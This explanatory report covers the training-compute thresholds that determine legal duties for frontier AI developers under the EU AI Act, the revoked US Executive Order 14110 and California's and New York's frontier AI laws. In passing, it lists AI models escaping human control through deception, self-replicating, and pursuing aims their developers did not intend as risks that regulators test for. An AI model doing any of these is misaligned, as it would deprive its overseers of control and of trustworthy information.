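# Training-Compute Thresholds for Frontier AI: Enforcement under the EU AI Act and the Revoked US Executive Order 14110

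## What is training compute, and why do laws use it to pick out AI models?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The US and the EU have both used it to decide which models bring extra legal duties for the companies that build them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company that puts such a model on the EU market then has extra duties on risk assessment, incidents and security.

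Both numbers count arithmetic steps. Lawmakers use that count as a proxy for how capable and how dangerous a new model will be, which they cannot easily measure in advance. The case for this proxy rests on how developers build these models and on a statistical regularity that researchers have found in the results.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in floating point, a format computers use for decimals. An AI model of the current type is mostly a very large collection of such numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Each repetition involves arithmetic with the weights, so the total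 number of operations grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip or computing cluster performs per second. The two are easy to confuse because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people also use "compute" to mean a processor's speed or the chips themselves. The difference mattered legally in the United States, where Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed.

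Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020 with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of them. No real training run sustains peak speed, because chips sit idle part of the time while data arrives from memory and from other chips. Engineers call the share of peak speed that a run achieves its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable working figure.

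The A100's successor, the H100, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million.

The cost of these chip-hours depends on when the developer rents the chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the chip-rental market, put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table applies these prices to the chip-hours above.

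| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 7 million | 70 million |
| Time on 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 293 days |
| Time on 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days |
| Rental at $2.35 an hour | $16 million | $165 million |
| Rental at $2.74 an hour | $19 million | $192 million |
| Rental at $3.53 an hour | $25 million | $248 million |

Heim and Koessler's estimates were much lower, at $7 million and $70 million. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour, which they called "rather optimistic", but price explains only part of the gap. At that rate, their totals would buy about 3.9 million and 39 million chip-hours. That would be enough only if the chips sustained some 70% of their 16-bit peak or did much of the work in a faster, less precise number format. All of these figures cover the final run alone and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. Reaching either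 threshold now costs less than the largest developers spend on a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier run, one at the leading edge of capability, at approximately $500 million.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, they train it on a very large and varied set of text, images or audio, which gives it broad knowledge and some understanding of context. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model".

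Post-training then refines the base model. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on chosen examples, such as radiological images. Another, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for outputs that people prefer, or for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Post-training can change a model substantially with little computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five- to twentyfold.

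Until recently, pre-training accounted for nearly all training operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre co-written by Heim, estimates that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 used in pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, the study gives a post-training share of about 20%, a shift the researchers say they would probably not have foreseen a year earlier. Outsiders can hardly judge how typical 20% is, because among the makers of reasoning models that the study names, only DeepSeek had published details of its methods and how it divided its compute.

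A law that sets a compute threshold has to specify which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training, partly because the other stages made up such a small share of the compute. The EU counts those other stages as well.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes computation. Recent models often answer better when they first generate long chains of intermediate reasoning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent progress to this and to post-training. A training-compute threshold does not count the computation used to run a model for users.

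### Why more compute has meant more capable models

A language model pre-trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. When researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes, loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, and they can extend the curve to forecast a larger model's loss before it is built. These regularities are called scaling laws. They are empirical findings about past models and are not guaranteed to continue.

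Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models from different developers, in which models with larger training runs also tend to have lower loss. The chart cannot isolate the effect of compute, because the newer models had both more chips and better training methods, but it is consistent with the controlled experiments.

Regulators care about what a model can do, which training compute predicts less reliably than it predicts loss. Erben and colleagues report that compute helps to predict average performance over many tasks but is a poor guide to performance on any single one. Some abilities seem to arrive suddenly while loss is improving gradually. Heim and Koessler attribute this partly to scoring. A test that accepts only the exactly right answer to a mathematics problem gives no credit to a model that is getting closer, so steady improvement looks like a jump.

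The link between capability and risk is even weaker. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be riskier. First, people can misuse them for worse things, or the models may pursue aims their developers did not intend. Second, more people will rely on them, so their failures can do more harm. But a more capable model may also fail less often, and Heim and Koessler concede that no data show which effect is larger. Risk also depends on circumstances, such as how many malicious actors have access and how well institutions cope with an attack. Compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, each imperfectly, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk.

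Developers have acted as if the scaling laws were reliable. Before about 2010, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every two years. Heim and Koessler put growth since then at about fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models and estimates that the largest runs "likely" used more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of these compute totals are estimates by people other than the developers.

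### The case for a first filter

Compute is a crude proxy for risk, but developers can estimate it before training begins. A large run ties up thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so they already calculate its size beforehand for their own budgets. A regulator can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. Some precautions the regulator may want, such as protecting the weights from theft, have to be in place during training. Heim and Koessler argue that a screening measure needs to be cheap and available early before it needs to be precise, and that none of the better proxies for risk is yet both cheap and early.

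They add that compute tracks cost. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations exempts university groups and most small firms, which could not afford that much compute, and regulates companies that can afford to comply. This advantage shrinks as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for the computation a dollar buys on AI chips, which would let steadily smaller companies reach a fixed threshold. Costs do not fall steadily, however, and H100 rental prices have recently risen.

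Compute is also hard to game. With a given training method, a developer who uses fewer operations gets a weaker model, which there is less reason to regulate. A score on a particular test is easier to adjust without much loss of real ability. But training methods keep improving, and better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. That is fair to developers, but the threshold misses a capable model either way.

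Finally, outsiders can in principle check a model's training compute. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Capability tests, by contrast, may require access to the model.

Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work as an "initial filter" that separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the many that almost certainly do not. They argue that a company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and examine what the model can do. The safeguards it must adopt should depend on evaluations and risk assessments, not on the threshold alone, because a model trained with a lot of compute may turn out to be fairly harmless, while a much smaller one may be dangerous. They allow an exception for a few precautions that make sense before the results are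 in, provided that the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

The underlying rule is that a cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. Other fields of regulation work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act classes platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union as very large online platforms, which must then assess the risks they create. Heim and Koessler would also keep compute out of most AI rules. Discrimination by a hiring tool depends on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

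By their reading, both the US order and the EU Act used training compute mostly as a filter. This use makes it easier to accept compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and the EU can still classify a dangerous model below the threshold by other means.

### Where the number comes from

A compute threshold works only if someone knows how much compute a model's training actually used, and that figure comes from the developer. The developer plans the run, owns or rents the chips, keeps the logs and adds up the total. Outsiders see little of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and governments have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, and even less for models that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade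 secrets.

Heim and Koessler present outside verification of compute as a possibility, writing that measurements would "ideally" be open to checking by several external parties. Erben and colleagues, writing a year later about the EU rule, distinguish between two tasks for a regulator, confirming that a declared figure is right and finding a large training run that a company never declared. They list ways to attempt both, but judge that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. In the meantime, providers calculate the totals that determine whether the EU presumption applies. A total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP falls outside it, and a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP falls inside it.

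## What did Executive Order 14110 require above 10^26 operations, and what is left of it?

The American threshold of 10^26 operations was ten times the European one and carried a lighter duty. A company training a model above it had to report to the federal government but needed no permission to train or release the model, and the order set no safety standard for the model to meet. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued. By then the Commerce Department had surveyed developers once and proposed two rules but finalized neither. California law now uses the same threshold, and a New York law will from 1 January 2027.

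### A duty to report, under a defence law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. The reporting duty in Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which exists to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The act lets the president require reports from companies, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

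In the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the duty. It fell on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined such a model as one that

- learns from broad data, generally without human labelling;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
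- works across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities.

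The last part of the definition depends on what a model can do, which a company cannot know for certain before training it. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for the models and computing clusters that companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Until it did so, interim conditions based on counts of operations applied. Companies had to report any model above the threshold, even if no one had shown that it could do the dangerous things in the definition.

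Developers had to report on three matters "on an ongoing basis":

- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them.

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but this did not require them to run more tests. The order used compute only to decide who had to report. It did not list a model's total training compute among the required information, though the department could have asked for that figure as part of the information on training.

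### Why 10^26, and why 10^23 for biology

The order's interim threshold for most models was 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closed a gap, since chips can also do some AI computation with integers. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

The order gave no reasons for either number. The most likely explanation for 10^26 is that it was just above the compute used to train the models of the time. Epoch AI, an outside research group that estimates training compute, puts GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Almost a year later, the Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) cited a survey by Epoch AI and still judged 10^26 to be above the training compute of "all or virtually all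 models in use".

A threshold at that level exempts every existing model and applies to the next generation, ideally while the developer is still planning it. But it won't stay above all models for long. The estimates in the previous section have training compute growing four- or fivefold a year, which would close a fivefold gap in little more than a year. The drafters evidently expected this, because they made the number provisional. Whether 10^26 still singles out the leading models depends on how developers now build them.

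The order's threshold for biological models was much lower, at 10^23 operations. At 40% utilisation, that takes about 70,000 H100 chip-hours, or 29 days on 100 chips. At the rental prices of autumn 2026 this costs roughly $190,000 to $250,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. At least one model, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, was already over the threshold; Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that it had taken about six times as much computation. The government presumably accepted this much wider coverage for biology because a narrow model can be dangerous in this field at a small fraction of the size of a general one.

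### How the model line and the cluster line fit together

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits a second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. Two machines were transitively connected if a chain of such links joined them.

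At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, it takes about 101,000 of these chips to reach 10^20. The link to the model threshold is simple division:

- At peak speed, 10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations a second = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days.
- At 40% utilisation, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A cluster just large enough to be reported could therefore train a reportable model in about a month at realistic utilization. The government would have learned of the cluster even if no one had yet declared a training run. The two reports could also come from different companies, because clusters often belong to cloud providers that rent them to developers.

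However, a cluster below the hardware threshold could still train a model above the 10^26 threshold. A cluster of 25,000 H100s falls well short of 10^20 operations a second, yet at 40% utilisation it reaches 10^26 operations in about 117 days. Its owner would not have had to report the hardware, so only the developer's own report would have revealed the model. The hardware threshold also applied to each site separately, so two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would have stayed below it even if a developer had linked them for one training run.

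The order also didn't specify which of a chip's advertised peak speeds counted as its "theoretical maximum." Nvidia advertises a second, doubled speed for the H100 that relies on sparsity, meaning that half of certain numbers in a calculation are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. At that speed, about 51,000 H100s would reach the threshold. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak again.

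### One survey and two proposals

The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and surveys the defence industry. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the bureau issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The survey is the only part of the reporting system that took full effect. The Defense Production Act makes such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, so what officials learned about the largest models did not become public.

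A survey of this type reaches only the companies the bureau knows to ask, and it covers only a single moment. On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule to replace the survey, with comments due by 11 October. Each quarter, any "covered U.S. person" would have had to notify the bureau by email, without being asked, of training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above the hardware line that were under way or planned for the next six months. The term included citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and organisations formed under American law, including universities and the organisations' foreign branches.

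After a company filed a short notice, the bureau would have sent it questions on the subjects covered by the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to answer requests for clarification. A company that stopped training at this scale would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

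The bureau kept 10^26 for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It changed the cluster definition in three ways:

| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data centre | No such condition |
| Networking | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Speed | 10^20 operations a second | Over 10^20 operations a second, without sparsity |

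Dropping the first condition would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings and joined by fast enough links. The higher networking speed would have excluded large collections of chips whose ordinary connections make them poorly suited to training one big model. Ruling out sparsity fixed the count at about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, though the proposal still did not specify a number format.

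The proposal was also more careful than the order about how to count operations. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which a chip can do in one step. The proposal counted this as two operations, in line with industry practice. Without such a rule, two honest companies could report totals that differ by a factor of two for identical training runs.

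The text also left unclear whether a company had to add up the operations from separate training stages. The trigger was "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, and the definition of training covered both pre-training and fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning some months later. The combined 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be reportable, but neither stage would be if they counted as separate runs.

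The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. The lower figure of zero is surprising, given that the bureau had already surveyed the industry, but it may reflect how few models anyone believed to be above 10^26 operations in 2024.

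Section 4.2(c) and (d) of the order dealt with cloud companies and had a different legal basis: the president's emergency economic powers and an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. They told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, and to ensure that foreign resellers of their services verified the identity of foreign customers. The department's proposal, published on 29 January 2024, would have required the providers themselves to run customer-identification programmes.

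For these foreign customers, until the department decided otherwise, a training run was reportable only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the hardware threshold. If a foreign company had trained the same model more slowly on 25,000 H100s, the run would not have been reportable.

Neither proposal became a final rule while the order stood. In AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry on the quarterly reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as neither enacted nor finalised. So the ongoing duty that the order announced in October 2023 never got a permanent procedure, and the department never replaced the interim thresholds.

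### Which order revoked it

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. That order, reproduced in full in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revokes 78 orders and memoranda of the previous administration and lists Order 14110 as the 59th.

Order 14148 revoked Order 14110, but papers on AI policy sometimes name Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is easy to make because Order 14148 covers everything from immigration to offshore drilling, while Order 14179 is about AI alone and, according to its opening section, "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" (Federal Register, 2025). But Order 14110 had already been revoked by then, and section 5 of Order 14179 refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

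Revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Order 14179 therefore directed three presidential advisers, working with the agencies, to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Order 14110 and identify those that stood in the way of American "AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed, and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. There was little to undo for the compute thresholds, because the survey was over and the rules were only proposals.

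Some of the legal foundations survived. The bureau got its power to survey industry through Order 13603, which is not on the list of 78. It could in principle send developers another mandatory survey without a new order, as long as Congress preserves that power when it periodically renews the Defense Production Act. Order 13984, the older order on identifying cloud customers, is not on the list either, and Trump confirmed in his letter that the emergency over cyberattacks continues. More recently, Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to coordinate on assessing how advanced models might serve offensive and defensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

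### An export rule that lasted four months

The Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again in its last week, this time to control exports. On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework mainly limited sales of advanced chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless anyone could download them. There were also exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of allied countries.

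Under Order 14110, a company that crossed the threshold had to answer questions in a report, but under the export rule it could face the much heavier consequence of losing the right to run its own model in a foreign data centre. Companies still assessed for themselves whether they had crossed the threshold, since exporters normally classify their own goods.

The export rule was based on export-control law, so the revocation of Order 14110 did not affect it. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The licensing requirement for weights therefore never had any practical effect.

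### California's definition

States had meanwhile adopted the 10^26 threshold. California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

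*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. California took the quoted phrase almost word for word from Order 14110, but dropped the order's lower threshold for biology models and its threshold for computing clusters. A specialised protein model is unlikely to count as a foundation model under this definition.

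California's total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, which settles the question the federal proposal had left open. The developer in the example above, with 8 × 10^25 operations in one stage and 3 × 10^25 in another, therefore has a frontier model in California. The statute does not mention computation used to generate artificial training data, or computation used for a larger model whose outputs help train a smaller one, so developers have to decide for themselves whether to count them.

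The duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train such a model and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the definition. A small company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute seems not to count, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

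Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

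Companies do not have to state their training compute in any of these documents. Each company adds up its own operations, compares the total with 10^26 and acts on the result. No state agency makes or confirms that decision, and a company that believes it is below the threshold has nothing to file. If the company is wrong, the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalties, would first have to establish how much computation it had used.

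An employee might provide that information. The statute protects staff who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, and so knows the chip-hours, may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

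The legislature was aware of the problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that decision is, and whether outside parties can verify it. It must also align the definition with any federal one, so far as that suits the law's purposes. The quarterly reporting rule would have supplied a federal definition. The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

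### New York's copy

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley, most of the changes brought it into line with California's law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

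New York uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and the same $500 million revenue test. As in California, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 operations. The law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for large developers rise to $3 million after a first violation.

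The larger difference is that New York requires registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years. A new office within the Department of Financial Services receives the statements and publishes a list of filers. The office has already opened registration, and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

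A public list lets competitors and journalists notice when a well-known developer has not registered and ask why, but the company still decides whether it belongs on the list. The statute requires the disclosure statement to give the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but not training compute. The office could ask every registered company for the compute total of each model without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and the law also lets the office consider further reporting requirements. That would give New York a figure that neither Order 14110 nor California's law expressly requires. The request would still miss any company that had concluded it was below 10^26, because that company would not be registered.

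## What does the EU AI Act require of a model trained above 10^25 operations?

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 operations and offers it in the EU must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

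Legally, the duties depend on what the model can do. Training above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that the model is among the most capable in existence, which the company can try to rebut. In practice, the threshold matters more than the act's wording suggests, because it is the main thing that obliges a company to notify the European Commission.

Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which appeared two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

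### A lower line at 10^23

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks, which is hard to check because nobody can list all the tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

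That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the act's preamble names a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation. Its earlier list of examples had included smaller models from academic groups and research non-profits, but it decided that these were not typical of what the act should cover.

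The compute threshold for counting as general-purpose is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, and neither is one that only plays chess or models the weather. A model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A specialised model therefore also stays outside the class of models with systemic risk, however much compute was used to train it. The EU act has no equivalent of the American order's threshold for biological models, so a narrow protein model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would probably fall outside these rules.

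A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is classed as having systemic risk.

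According to the European Commission, the technical documentation must cover the computing resources used in training, and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can ask to see it. A provider that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations therefore doesn't have to send a notification, but it should still keep a record of its compute unless the open-source exemption applies. California does not require this of companies below its threshold.

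### A test of capability and a presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is a relative standard, and the Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. A company would have to compare its model with its competitors' best models, using benchmarks and other technical tools that the Commission is supposed to specify in secondary legislation. The Commission had not yet done so when the guidelines came out.

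Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. *Recital 111* describes compute as one relevant approximation of capability and notes that a model's full abilities may become clear only after its release. It also calls the number an "initial threshold", which the Commission can amend.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and finds that it equals the best models on every benchmark. The legal test in Article 51 is capability, so read literally, it puts that model in the upper class at once, and the developer should notify the European Commission. Under the narrower guidelines, however, only the 10^25 threshold and a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities trigger notification, until the Commission adopts further criteria. For a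 new model, the only automatic trigger is therefore the compute total. In its answers to frequent questions, the Commission confirms that it does not expect providers below 10^25 to notify it or to follow the extra safety rules unless it has designated their model.

The 10^25 threshold entered the act only in the final negotiations, about six weeks after President Biden signed the American order. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament in June 2023. Their negotiators informally agreed on a compromise text on 9 December 2023, according to europeansources.info.

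Recital 111 gives no calculation for the 10^25 threshold. At the time, the threshold was just below GPT-4's estimated training compute, which suggests that the EU meant its safety duties to apply to the most advanced models already in use, not only the next generation.

### From estimate to notification

The act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based. A provider from outside the EU, such as an American developer, must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market.

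The developer must estimate the model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. The estimate includes the later stages of training and some of the computation used to generate synthetic data. In this case it comes to 2.3 × 10^25 operations.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". In the second case, the two weeks start when the developer completes its estimate. The preamble justifies this on the grounds that large runs require advance planning.

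The early start matters because large clusters train models quickly. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, this run would pass 10^25 operations on the third day and finish within a week. If the two weeks began only when the run crossed the threshold, the Commission might not hear about the model until pre-training was over.

A developer that estimated 9 × 10^24 operations would not have to notify anyone yet, but it would have to track the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. If a later round of reinforcement learning was going to push the total over the threshold, the two-week notification period would start then.

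The guidelines ask for two things in particular in the notification:

- the estimated compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
- a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations it made where precise information was missing.

The provider submits these through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 requires "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the condition, but the guidelines do not mention chip logs, cloud invoices or other records behind the total. The AI Office therefore first receives the provider's own total and its account of the method.

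Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### Contesting the classification

A provider that thinks its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk can include its arguments in the notification. It must show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, its arguments must be substantiated well enough to call the presumption of systemic risk "manifestly" into question.

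The provider's most promising argument is that its model will not match the most advanced models. Since the notification may come before training, the provider can rely on forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from the scaling curves of its smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, and the tools it will use.

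The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 should therefore have a better chance of exemption than one at 8 × 10^25, and its chances should improve as the most advanced models are trained with more compute. As the threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can exempt models that barely exceed it, but only one at a time and after the provider has argued for the exemption.

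Article 52 provides no equally clear way to end the systemic-risk classification of a model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. The provider must submit its arguments against classification "with" the notification, and the act's procedure for later reassessment applies only to models that the Commission has designated. However, the European Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider new information after the notification.

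The Commission does not exempt a highly capable model on the ground that its provider plans safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests and a filter that blocks whatever slips through. In its view the model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are a way of meeting the duty to reduce them. If safeguards were a ground for exemption, a provider could use them to leave the systemic-risk class and would then no longer have a duty under the act to maintain them.

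Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear its response and let it see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for this. Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If it did, a developer could file weak arguments and release its model unassessed while the Commission considered them. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties will have applied from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider.

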